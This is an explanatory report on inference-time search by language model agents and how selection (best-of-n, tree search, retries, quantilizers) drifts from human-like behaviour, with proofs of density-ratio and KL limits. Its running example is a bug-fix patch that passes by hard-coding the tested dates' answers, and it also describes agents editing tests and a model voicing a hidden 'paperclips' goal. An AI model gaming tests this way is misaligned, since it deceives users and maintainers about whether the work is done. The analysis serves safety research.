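# Inference-time search by language model agents, and how far selection moves them from human-like behaviour

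## Language model agents and the behaviour they imitate

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, chooses actions. The program runs the commands, edits or web searches that the model writes, and returns the results to the model as text. Inference-time search is a family of methods for getting better results from such an agent without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The program collects several attempts, or several candidates for the next action, scores them and keeps the best.

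Because the model learned from text that people wrote, an attempt picked at random tends to look like something a person might do, but the one selected from several hundred may not. Researchers have used proofs, controlled experiments and observations of agents at work to study how far the two differ and which limits on search would keep them close.

### From predicted text to a course of action

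*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes pre-training, the first phase of training. The model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation, and learns to predict what comes next. Predicting human documents well requires knowing a lot about humans. To continue a forum thread plausibly, for example, a model has to capture the participants' aims, tempers and writing habits.

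The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so a command of five tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.59.

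*Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) describes a parser that maps the sampled text to a valid action, or to a null result when it finds none. Different wordings can map to the same action, so the action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those wordings. Changing the sampling settings to make unlikely tokens more frequent also changes the distribution over actions, even if the weights stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the resulting mapping is called a policy. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a policy as a map from the history so far to a probability distribution over actions.

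The scaffold is the program around the model. It calls the model repeatedly, runs its actions and selects what to keep. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats an agent's overall policy as a combination of the model's own choices and the scaffold's rules for prompting, memory and tool use. The tools themselves belong to the environment. Search is part of the scaffold, so developers can add or remove it without changing the model.

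A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and the observations it receives during one attempt at a task. *BACAM* (2026), a paper on merging agents, also counts the reasoning that the model writes before each action. With o for an observation, r for reasoning, a for an action and h for the history up to that step, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

$$P(\xi) = P(o_0)\prod_{i} \pi(r_i, a_i \mid h_i)\; E(o_{i+1} \mid h_i, a_i)$$

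where π is the policy and E is the environment's response. The model supplies one factor at each step and the world supplies the other. A wrong action early on changes the next observation, and through it everything that follows.

Any particular trajectory is rare, even an ordinary one. A sequence of thirty actions, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 4% before counting the probabilities of the environment's responses, and real trajectories are often far less likely. So when people say that extreme behaviour is rare under a model, they have to mean that a class of trajectories, such as all those in which the agent tampers with the tests, has a low combined probability.

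The base policy is the language model as it acts when the scaffold samples it once, without choosing among several outputs. Its outputs form the base distribution.

### One bug, many patches

*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) gives an example trajectory of an agent fixing a software bug. The agent opens the file mentioned in the bug report, finds a wrong comparison operator and edits it, runs the tests, and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). Suppose the bug is in a function that should return all the bookings in a range of dates but leaves out the last day because someone typed "less than" instead of "less than or equal to".

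SWE-bench Verified is a standard collection of such problems. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes it as 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each with a bug report, a frozen copy of the code and a program that runs the tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists two sets of tests, Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the broken code and should pass after the repair, while Pass-to-Pass tests already pass and should continue to do so.

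Here the test suite is the verifier, meaning anything that scores or accepts an attempt. A verifier can also be a trained model that predicts how people would rate the work, or a language model prompted to grade it. The proxy score is the verifier's output, in this case the number of tests the patch passes. True quality is how well the attempt does what the user wants. For a bug in a shared project, a reasonable standard is whether the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, would accept the patch.

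Maintainers would often reject AI agents' patches that pass a benchmark's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by AI agents, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so METR scaled its results to that baseline. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem.

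METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and none of the feedback that human contributors normally get, and that the newest model in the sample dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since. The single attempt is useful here because it means nobody had picked these patches out of a large pool for their test results, yet the proxy score already differed from true quality.

*LatentSift* (2026) describes how selection usually works for software agents. A fixed policy generates K candidate trajectories for a task, each ending in a patch, and a selection procedure returns one of them. The procedure combines a language model's judgement of the candidates with the results of running tests, some of which a language model wrote for the purpose. It has no access to the held-out tests that determine whether the chosen patch succeeds. The paper compares the success rate of the chosen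 patches with an oracle rate, the share of tasks for which at least one of the K candidates would have succeeded. No selector can beat the oracle rate, because it can only return a patch that the policy produced.

That experiment uses held-out tests to represent true quality, whereas METR treats the same kind of tests as the proxy. Neither usage is wrong, because whether a measure counts as a proxy depends on whether a better standard is available to compare it with.

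The simplest selection rule, best-of-n, draws n samples from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. An agent can also use stepwise selection, choosing among several candidate actions at each step of a run.

### The hope, and why sampling many times strains it

Few programmers respond to a failing test by deleting it, and fewer still break into the machine that runs it. An agent that samples from what programmers do should therefore rarely do either. The hope is that the model inherits people's moderation along with their skills, because extreme acts are rare in the data.

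Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to detect, whereas an advanced imitator is assumed to be a good one. They also rebut six counterarguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator that pursues its own goals. According to one, accurate prediction requires decisions about what to think about, these decisions serve a goal, and seizing power helps with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation, so the simplest model it could form of their consequences would include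 only effects within the computation.

The argument is fairly persuasive about a faithful imitator of people, but a language model imitates documents, which contain many things that people do not do. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay that otherwise credits imitation for most of the good behaviour of current models, notes that much of the training data is fiction or raw data dumps. For example, Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock motive in stories about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that the later stages of training would have rewarded that goal, so the model more likely took it from the stories.

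*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, illustrates the worry about selection with a model that imitates a biologist. One sample is about as capable as a good human biologist and about as dangerous. The best of very many samples may come from the same biologist on the best day of a career, from one more able than anybody alive, or from a deceptive AI posing as a biologist, since each of these has some probability under the model. A commenter on the post expects the statistical downside of filtering to matter little compared with the danger that the training distribution was never safe.

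Suppose that, in 100 attempts at the booking bug, 30 correct the operator, 69 fail the tests, and one passes by recognising the test dates and returning the expected answers for those dates only. If all passing patches get the same score and the scaffold picks one at random, filtering raises the share of cheating patches only slightly, from 1% to 1 in 31, or about 3%.

Suppose instead that one old test required the wrong behaviour but everything else stayed the same. The honest repair would fail that test, and the cheat would pass every test. The model would still cheat just as rarely, but the scaffold would select the cheat whenever it appeared. With 100 draws, the probability of at least one cheat is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That probability approaches 100% as the number of draws grows, whereas in the first case the cheat's share never rises above about 3%, however many patches the scaffold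 collects.

The density ratio is how many times more likely an outcome is after selection than under the base policy. For the cheating patch, it is about 3 in the first case and 63 in the second. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over selected outcomes, and it measures total distance from the base policy. Both measure optimization pressure, the degree to which selection favours high-scoring outcomes. Neither measures whether those outcomes are good. If the honest repair had been the rare patch and the verifier had been sound, selection would have made the honest repair more likely in the same way. Over-optimization occurs when more selection keeps raising the proxy score while true quality falls.

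Early work on board games suggests that search can make play stronger without making it less human-like. Imitation predicts human moves well but may play below expert strength, while unconstrained search plays strongly but in ways that people can find hard to follow. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) penalised search for departing from an imitation policy. In chess and Go, this method played better than imitation alone and predicted human moves more accurately. In Diplomacy, a game of alliances played here without messages, it predicted human moves as accurately as imitation and played much better. However, these games have exact scores, whereas a fix for the booking bug is judged by a test suite, which is a less exact measure.

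Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized this hope with the quantilizer, a rule that ranks the actions in the base distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, suggests human actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take them, as one possible base distribution. It also reports an upper limit on expected cost that rises as q shrinks.

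### Three places where optimization enters

From here on, this report covers selection by the scaffold during a run, with the model's weights fixed. This is one of three things that can push an agent's behaviour towards high scores, and the other two make it harder to study.

After pre-training, and before any inference-time search, developers use rewards to adjust the model's weights so that responses they favour become more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. *Foom & Doom 2* gives an explicit guess at how the effect compares with that of pre-training. A correct answer to a hard proof might have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ in an untrained network, 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after training on checkable answers. If these figures are roughly right, nearly all of the increase, measured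 in orders of magnitude, comes from imitation during pre-training.

Search can also cover the remaining factor of 300, from a 0.1% success rate to 30%. With a perfect proof-checker, a set of about 357 samples from the 0.1% model has a 30% chance of containing a correct proof. Reward training overwrites the model's original distribution, but search leaves it intact, so it is still available for comparison when the search is switched off.

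The third place is inside a single long output. Before it acts, a model may write out several possible repairs for the booking function, find a flaw in all but one, and go ahead with that one. This may function as search, but by the definition above it is one draw from the base policy, because no outside program scored the repairs and there is no pool of rejected attempts to count.

The model that a search starts from may not be a pure imitator of humans. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) described all the leading language models of the time as reward-trained agents, kept close to a purely predictive model by a penalty on KL divergence. (They call that predictive model the "base policy"; here the term means the model that the scaffold actually samples, including any reward training.) They argue that the penalty stops being reliable for an advanced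 agent when the predictive model is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour, which assigns probability to many explanations of what it has observed. Two of the paper's four authors, Cohen and Hutter, also defend pure imitators. The positions are consistent because their confidence in imitation did not extend to an optimizer tied to an imitator.

How far reward training has moved current models from human behaviour has to be measured. Marks and colleagues expect that scaling it up massively would make models less like their pre-trained originals. They also report, as an impression, that they had not seen human-like personas become a worse guide to model behaviour during 2025, when such training grew substantially. The distance from people to the base policy is separate from the distance between the base policy and whatever selection returns, and the density ratio measures only the second.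 If training had already moved the base policy far from human behaviour, an agent could keep the ratio close to 1 and still behave unlike any person.

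## How agents search: trees, reranking, plans and retries

A developer can change how an agent searches without changing the model's weights. The scaffold can compare finished patches, single commands or written plans, or it can check each new attempt against a passing score. The booking bug, in which a function leaves out the last day of a date range, is small enough to illustrate all four procedures. The agent works on a copy of the project's code, and the scaffold scores the work with the test suite or a prompted language model.

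### Reranking finished attempts

Trajectory reranking is best-of-n applied to whole runs. The scaffold starts the agent n times from the same clean copy, waits for each attempt to end in a patch, and returns the patch with the highest score.

```
for i = 1 to n:
    restore the original code
    attempt[i] = run the agent until it submits a patch
    score[i] = verifier(attempt[i])
return the attempt with the highest score
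```

The scaffold selects one of the n trajectories only after every attempt has finished, then discards the rest. A run that went wrong at its second command therefore still uses its full share of computing time. However, scoring is comparatively easy, because the verifier can test a complete patch instead of predicting whether a half-finished edit will work.

*LatentSift* described this arrangement for software agents. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) called it "parallel scaling" and studied it in agents that also search the web, use tools and answer questions about long documents. Their scaffold samples K independent trajectories and picks one by majority vote or by asking a language model to judge.

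Voting works only if different attempts can count as the same answer. Two patches may make the same repair with different variable names, so a scaffold for software would have to compare what the patches do. Voting also favours whatever the base policy does most often, whereas a judge that scores attempts can pick an answer that appeared once in a hundred. In the earlier booking example with a flawed old test, the single cheat gets the highest score. A vote would return the honest repair, which 30 of the 100 patches share, provided that the 69 wrong ones are wrong in many different ways.

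### Tree search

Unlike reranking, tree search can abandon a bad start because it scores unfinished trajectories. The root of the tree is the starting state (the untouched code and the bug report). Each action leads to a new state, from which further actions branch.

Three settings control the size of the tree. The branching factor b is the number of candidate actions tried from one state, the depth d is the maximum number of actions from the root, and the budget c is the number of states the search may examine before it has to commit. The frontier is the list of states waiting to be examined. A value function scores each state by how likely it is to lead to success. Backtracking means returning to an earlier state to try a different action.

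*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied tree search to language models, drawing on work that Newell, Shaw and Simon began in the 1950s. Each branch is a "thought", a piece of text short enough that the model can produce varied candidates and long enough that it can judge them. In one task, the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each thought is a single equation, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves three numbers. The model proposes equations, then rates the chance of reaching 24 from each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program samples each rating three times and keeps the five best sets after each of the three steps.

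That is breadth-first search, which advances a small group of states together. Yao and colleagues also used depth-first search, which follows the most promising branch until it reaches an answer or its value falls below a threshold, and then backtracks. In both, the same language model proposes and judges the steps, whereas earlier game-playing programs relied on value functions that people programmed by hand or trained for the purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the method much as it was in 2023, with a thought generator, a state evaluator and a choice of breadth-first or depth-first search.

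#### Best-first search

An agent's actions change its environment, whereas a tree of thoughts contains only text. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for agents that operate websites. It uses best-first search, which always examines the highest-priority state in the frontier, wherever that state lies in the tree. A slightly simplified version of the algorithm follows.

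```
frontier = {current state}
best = current state
repeat up to c times:
    take the highest-priority state from the frontier
    return to that state and score it with the value function
    if the score is the highest so far, record the state as best
    if the score reaches the success threshold, stop searching
    if the state is fewer than d actions deep:
        sample b candidate actions and run each of them
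        add the resulting states to the frontier
go to the best state and start a new search from there
```

Suppose the agent has opened the right file. Its candidate actions might be to correct the operator, add a day to the end date, run the tests, print some bookings or open the calendar module. Adding a day looks like a repair, so the search may follow that branch for a while. When a test run shows a booking from the following morning, the value function gives the branch a low score. The scaffold eventually returns to the unedited file and tries correcting the operator, discarding the longer branch before it becomes a finished patch.

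Koh and colleagues set b and d to 5 and c to 20. Their value function is a prompted model that judges from screenshots of the run so far whether the agent has succeeded (1 point), is on the right track (0.5) or has failed (0). The scaffold averages 20 such judgements. It examines up to 20 states before committing to the best one, and the agent may take at most five committed actions per task. New states enter the frontier with their parent's score, because scoring each one immediately would require more backtracking.

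How the scaffold picks candidate actions affects how human-like the agent's behaviour is. It samples 20 outputs from the model, counts how often each action occurs and branches on the five most frequent. An action with a 1% chance appears in 20 samples only about 18% of the time, and it must still rank among the top five. The search therefore first favours actions the base policy takes often, then repeatedly chooses among them by score.

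#### Monte Carlo tree search

Best-first search can spend its whole budget on a branch that the value function wrongly likes. Monte Carlo tree search guards against this by giving extra credit to branches it has rarely tried, and by revising its values when an attempt finishes. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted it to agents. At each level of the tree the search moves to the child state s with the highest value of

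$$\mathrm{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

where V(s) is the state's current value, N(s) is the number of visits to it, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent, and w sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. Zhou and colleagues normally set w to 1.

Suppose the search has visited the opened file ten times. It has tried "add a day" seven times, with an average value of 0.8, and "correct the operator" twice, with an average of 0.5. The formula gives 0.8 + 0.57 = 1.37 for adding a day and 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57 for correcting the operator. Monte Carlo tree search therefore tries correcting the operator next, while a search guided by value alone would try adding a day again.

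```
repeat up to k times:
    from the root, follow the highest UCT down to a state with no children
    sample n actions there, run them, and score the new states
    continue from the most promising one until the attempt ends
    if the environment reports success, return this trajectory
    update the average value of every state along the path
    write a note on what went wrong and add it to later prompts
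return the attempt with the highest value
```

A branch's value is the running average of its rewards. If an eighth visit to "add a day" fails and earns a reward of 0, the branch's value falls from 0.8 to (0.8 × 7 + 0) / 8 = 0.7. After a few more failures, the search would favour other branches even without the bonus for rarely visited ones.

Before any attempt has finished, the value of a new state is a weighted average of the model's own rating of the trajectory and a self-consistency score. The model rates the trajectory after receiving the environment's response. The self-consistency score is higher for actions that the model samples repeatedly from the same state. It has half the weight in the question-answering tests and a fifth in the programming and shopping tests, so here too part of the value rewards typical behaviour.

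The meaning of "success" depends on how each test was set up. In question answering, the agent learned from the environment during the search whether its answer was correct. Zhou and colleagues took this set-up from earlier work, but no agent would have that feedback with a real user's question. In programming, a language model wrote the tests that guided the search, and a separate real test suite graded the final choice. Each "action" in the programming tests was a complete program, so the tree resembled an organised series of retries more than a search over individual commands.

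#### Choosing one action at a time

A scaffold can also work without keeping a frontier. At each step, it samples several candidate actions, scores them, takes the best and discards the rest. This greedy stepwise selection uses far fewer calls than a full tree, but it depends heavily on the value function because a bad choice stays in the trajectory.

Two papers from 2025 therefore train the value function. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) uses tree search to collect examples of what happens after an action, and trains a small model on them. Before it scores a web page, the trained model writes out the best next action and the page it predicts will follow. In the paper's shopping tests, the agent picks the highest-scoring option at every step.

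*QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent explore a tree of trajectories and labels each action with the best final reward found on any path that continues from it, reduced somewhat according to how many steps away that reward is. A network trained to predict these labels then guides each step of a new run. The labels are optimistic, so an edit that led to failure in nineteen continuations and success in one is labelled according to the success. The scaffold therefore tends to choose actions that can lead to success, even if the agent would usually fail after taking them.

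### Choosing a plan before acting

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) is an early source of the plan-then-act pattern. Its prompt has the model understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out step by step. The model writes one plan and follows it, so its output is still a single draw from the base policy, under a different prompt. Selection occurs only if the scaffold generates several plans and chooses among them.

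```
plans = sample m written plans for the bug report
chosen = the plan that the verifier rates highest
run the agent once, with the chosen plan in its context
```

For the booking bug, one plan might be to write a test that reproduces the fault, correct the comparison and run the whole test suite. A second might be to rewrite all the date handling, and a third to add a special case for the last day. The scaffold picks one of these plans before the agent touches any files. Every command after that is an ordinary sample from the base policy with the chosen plan in its context.

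Yao and colleagues did something similar in a creative writing task that asked for four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. The model first wrote five short plans, then voted on which to use. Yao and colleagues recommend voting when, as in this task, success is hard to score directly.

Discarding a plan wastes little work, but plans are hard to check. A test suite cannot run on a plan, so the verifier has to score it on how sensible it sounds, and a plan can sound sensible while relying on a function that does not exist. Even a short plan can also affect many later actions. If the chosen plan includes editing the tests, an agent that would rarely have edited them unprompted may well do so when it reaches that step, even though the scaffold never selected that action itself.

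*PlanGEN* (2025) also searches over the steps within a plan. Its tree-search versions use separate prompts to generate only the next step, score that step against the problem and its constraints, and check whether the plan is complete. Planning in these versions therefore involves repeated selection among steps.

### Retrying after a failure

A retry loop judges attempts one at a time and stops at the first one that the verifier accepts.

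```
notes = empty
repeat up to n times:
    restore the original code
    attempt = run the agent with the bug report and the notes
    if the verifier accepts the attempt, return it
    add feedback on the failure to the notes    (omit for independent retries)
```

Without the last line, every attempt is a fresh sample from the same base distribution. With the earlier rates for the booking bug (30% honest repairs and 1% cheats, all of which pass), the loop needs about 3.2 attempts on average. Its patch is as likely to be honest as one picked at random from the passing patches in a large pool, but the loop generates far fewer patches.

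The pass mark matters a lot when the verifier is flawed. If one old test requires the wrong behaviour, a loop that requires a perfect score rejects every honest repair and runs until it finds a patch that cheats, which takes 100 attempts on average. A loop that allows one failing test stops much sooner and usually returns an honest repair, as long as the bad patches fail at least two tests. Reranking has no pass mark, since it always selects the highest-scoring candidate.

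*Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines independent retries with reranking in an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. When a run reaches its step limit or makes no progress, the scaffold deletes the searches and reasoning, keeps only the question and the standing instructions, and starts again. The same model checks each candidate answer as it arrives and, at the end, judges all the candidates together. The agent can make up to 600 tool calls.

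#### Retries that remember

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the agent carry lessons from one attempt to the next. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model reads the failed trajectory and writes a note about what went wrong. After a failed repair of the booking function, the model might write that adding a day to the end date let in bookings from the following morning, and that the comparison itself needs changing. The scaffold resets the environment and adds the note to the actor's context, usually keeping only the last one to three notes to keep the prompt from getting too long.

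The evaluator can be a very simple rule. In a set of text-based household tasks, it triggered a new attempt when the agent had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. In the baseline runs, the scaffold reset the environment and tried again without the reflection, so the comparison isolates its effect.

Reflexion is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes home-automation agents with a Reflexion loop that keeps at most three notes and drops the oldest first. Its evaluator scores the history after every action, whereas the original scored it only at the end of an attempt. Zhou and colleagues also include reflections in their tree search, so later branches start from different prompts than earlier ones.

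This change of context makes feedback hard to analyse as selection. In independent retries, the agent has a 1% chance of writing the cheating patch each time. Once the context contains a note, the model samples from a different distribution, and that chance may rise or fall. A note explaining the faulty comparison makes the honest repair more likely, while one listing the failing dates and the answers the tests expected contains everything the agent needs to write the cheat. Counting attempts is then no longer enough to work out how far the result is from the original base distribution.

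Some methods extend an attempt without selecting among alternatives. In one, which Li and colleagues call "sequential scaling", the scaffold replaces the agent's final action with an instruction to continue each time the agent tries to finish, until the history reaches a set length. This produces a single trajectory, with no resets or rejected attempts, under a prompt that keeps changing.

Feedback can also be used in training. Zhu and colleagues had a verifier diagnose failed trajectories, reran the agent with the diagnosis, and used the runs that then reached the correct answer only as training data.

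These are all research systems. They show that reranking, stepwise selection, searches over plans and reflective retries were in use in 2025 and 2026, but they are weak evidence of how often commercial agents use each method.

### Where the discarded branches run

When Yao and colleagues' search discards an equation in the Game of 24, nothing outside the program changes, but a web agent may already have placed an order by the time its search discards that action. The consequences depend on whether the search runs in the real environment, in a copy the scaffold can reset, or in a model's prediction of the environment.

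Zhou and colleagues argue that many language model tasks are easy to rewind, because a program can paste the earlier text back into the model's input. But this does not restore a database row that the agent has overwritten. They do list the ability to revert to an earlier state as an assumption of their method, and note that it holds in their programming and simulated shopping tests.

Koh and colleagues ran their searches on self-hosted copies of websites. To backtrack, the scaffold resets the site and replays the actions that led to the chosen state, since the browser's back button can lose typed text and scroll position. Replaying works because their test sites always respond the same way to the same actions. It could fail on a live booking site, where another customer might take the last room between the first visit and the replay.

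They say that a search on real sites would have to exclude destructive actions, which irreversibly change a site and make backtracking hard. They suggest a classifier that recognises such actions in advance, or fixed rules where the developer knows which pages are off limits. The check has to come before the action because their algorithm runs each candidate before scoring the resulting state. They consider reranking harder to make safe, since each attempt has to run to completion before the value function can score it.

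The booking bug is a favourable case because the scaffold can put each branch in its own isolated copy of the code and delete it afterwards. But suppose the project's tests send confirmation emails through a live service, and each branch has a 1% chance of emailing a batch of real customers. With 20 branches, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%, even if the verifier rejects every such branch. The density ratio compares only the returned outcome with the base policy, so it doesn't measure what the rejected branches did.

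Searching in a predicted environment avoids these effects. Reasoning via Planning, an earlier method that Zhou and colleagues contrast with their own, has the language model predict the result of each action. Mendes and Ritter's value model does this for one step ahead. But the predictions can be wrong. Mendes and Ritter give the example of a "close" button on a web page, which might close the current view or abandon the whole task. A search that selects branches with high predicted values will also tend to select branches where the prediction is too optimistic.

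The table compares the procedures in their usual forms.

| Procedure | Unit of selection | Selections per task | Does the context change between attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory reranking | Finished trajectory | One, among n attempts | No |
| Best-first tree search | Unfinished trajectory | One commitment per search, after up to c choices of which state to examine; at most five commitments in the tests by Koh and colleagues | No, each branch has only its own history |
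| Monte Carlo tree search | Branch at each level of the tree, then a finished trajectory | One per level on each of up to k passes, plus the final choice | Yes in the version by Zhou and colleagues, which adds notes on failures |
| Greedy stepwise selection | Single action | One per action | There is only one attempt |
| Plan-then-act | Written plan | One, among m plans; repeated choices among plan steps in *PlanGEN* | No between candidate plans; the chosen plan then joins the context |
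| Independent retries | Finished trajectory | One decision to accept or reject per attempt, up to n | No |
| Retries with feedback | Finished trajectory | One decision to accept or reject per attempt, up to n | Yes, each failure adds feedback |

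## What one selection can do: the mathematics of choosing the best of several samples

When a scaffold selects once among samples from the base policy, it can raise the probability of an outcome only by a limited factor, however bad its verifier is. The short proof is simplest for the quantilizer, a rule Jessica Taylor proposed, and a small change extends it to best-of-n.

### The quantilizer's limit

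Write D(a) for the base probability of an outcome a, such as a finished patch. A q-quantilizer takes the highest-scoring outcomes until their combined base probability reaches q, then samples one of them in proportion to its base probability. This multiplies the probability of every outcome above the cut-off by 1/q and reduces the probability of every outcome below it to zero. An outcome exactly on the cut-off ends up somewhere in between. With Q for the quantilizer's distribution, every outcome therefore satisfies

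$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

At q = 1 the rule is the same as the base policy. As q approaches zero, it always returns the highest-scoring outcome the base policy can produce.

In the version of the booking bug with a flawed old test, cheating patches rank first and make up 1% of draws, and honest repairs rank second and make up 30%. A 0.1-quantilizer samples at random from the top 10% of draws. One-tenth of these are cheats and the rest are honest repairs, so it returns a cheat 10% of the time. A 0.01-quantilizer samples only from the top 1%, so it always returns a cheat.

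Now suppose that each outcome has a hidden cost c(a), which the proxy score misses and which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The first step replaces each probability with its upper limit, which cannot lower the sum because no cost is negative. The last sum is the base policy's expected cost. According to MIRI, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that.

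If a cheating patch costs the booking company $1,000 and no other patch costs anything, the base policy costs $10 per task on average. With the flawed test, the 0.1-quantilizer costs $100, which is exactly the limit. With sound tests, the cheats tie with the honest repairs and the cost is about $32. To apply the limit, the developer needs to know the average cost when the agent runs without selection, but not which outcomes are costly.

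A retry loop with no memory and no cap on attempts is also a quantilizer, with q equal to the base policy's pass rate. In the booking example, q is 0.31 with sound tests and 0.01 when the scaffold requires a perfect score on the flawed test suite. The optimization pressure here depends on how hard it is to pass. Raising the limit from a hundred attempts to a thousand hardly changes that pressure if most runs stop after three.

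### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best rule of its kind. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theorem with a proof. True quality is the proxy score U plus a hidden part I, which in Taylor's setting is zero or negative. The designer knows only that the base policy's average hidden loss is at most k. The quantilizer's true quality is then, on average, at least

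$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

No rule can guarantee more. If another rule's largest density ratio is t, an adversary who sets the hidden losses can put them all on the outcome a with that ratio. If the base policy returns a with probability D(a), a loss of k/D(a) keeps the base policy's average loss at k. The other rule returns a t times as often, so its average loss is tk, which is also the worst case for a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

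The quantilizer also has the highest expected proxy score of any rule whose density ratio stays within t. It gives the highest-scoring outcome as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, and so on until no probability is left. So for any rule, some quantilizer has at least as high an expected proxy score and no greater worst-case loss.

This claim concerns the worst case, and a designer who knows where the verifier's errors lie may do better with another rule. It also requires every returned outcome to have some probability under the base policy, because an outcome that the base policy never produces could have any hidden loss without affecting the known average. Carey shows that this requirement undermines some natural compromises between imitation and optimization, such as picking the single action that maximizes a weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to the demonstrations.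 If actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, any exact action has a base probability of zero, and the rule has no guarantee.

The theorem does not specify which q to choose. Suppose that proxy scores under the base policy are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 2 points. The top fraction q then has an average score of 100 − 50q, so the guarantee is 100 − 50q − 2/q. The guarantee is 48 with no selection (q = 1), peaks at 80 when q = 0.2, and falls to about −100 when q = 0.01. Reducing q from 0.2 to 0.01 raises the average proxy score by less than 10 points but raises the possible hidden loss from 10 points to 200. If k is 50 or more, the best choice is not to select.

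In some cases no value of q gives good results. If the test suite is so wrong that only cheats can pass it, a large q returns mostly failures and a small q returns mostly cheats. MIRI mentions Taylor's related finding that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Best-of-n

Few scaffolds use an explicit quantilizer, but best-of-n has a similar limit. If a class of harmful outcomes, such as all patches that delete customer data, has a combined base probability of p, best-of-n can return one of them only if at least one of the n draws belongs to the class. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. The density ratio of any outcome, or class of outcomes, is therefore at most n.

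Selecting the best of 100 samples can raise the probability of a harm from 1 in 100,000 to at most 1 in 1,000. The probability approaches that limit only if the verifier ranks the harm above nearly everything else.

The argument doesn't depend on the scores, so it covers any procedure that returns one of n draws from the base policy, including a majority vote or a language model acting as judge. It also covers side effects, because the probability that any of the 100 attempts contains the harm is at most 1 in 1,000, whether or not the scaffold keeps that attempt. It doesn't cover retries with feedback, because notes from earlier attempts change the distribution that later attempts are drawn from. Nor does it cover an agent that selects at every step, because each selection can multiply the ratio again.

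#### How far best-of-n moves the whole distribution

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution follows from the ranks of the outcomes. An outcome's rank u is the share of the base distribution that it outscores, assuming no ties. The best of n draws has rank u or lower only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹, is the ratio of the best-of-n density to the base density at rank u. With 100 draws, outcomes at the top become 100 times as likely, while an outcome that beats 95% of the base distribution becomes less likely, at about 0.62 times its original probability.

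Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected outcomes gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) give the same expression as an upper limit in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. They credit it to Beirami and colleagues, who assumed that the set of outputs is finite and that each output has a different reward. They also report that Mroueh obtained similar limits without assuming that the rewards differ.

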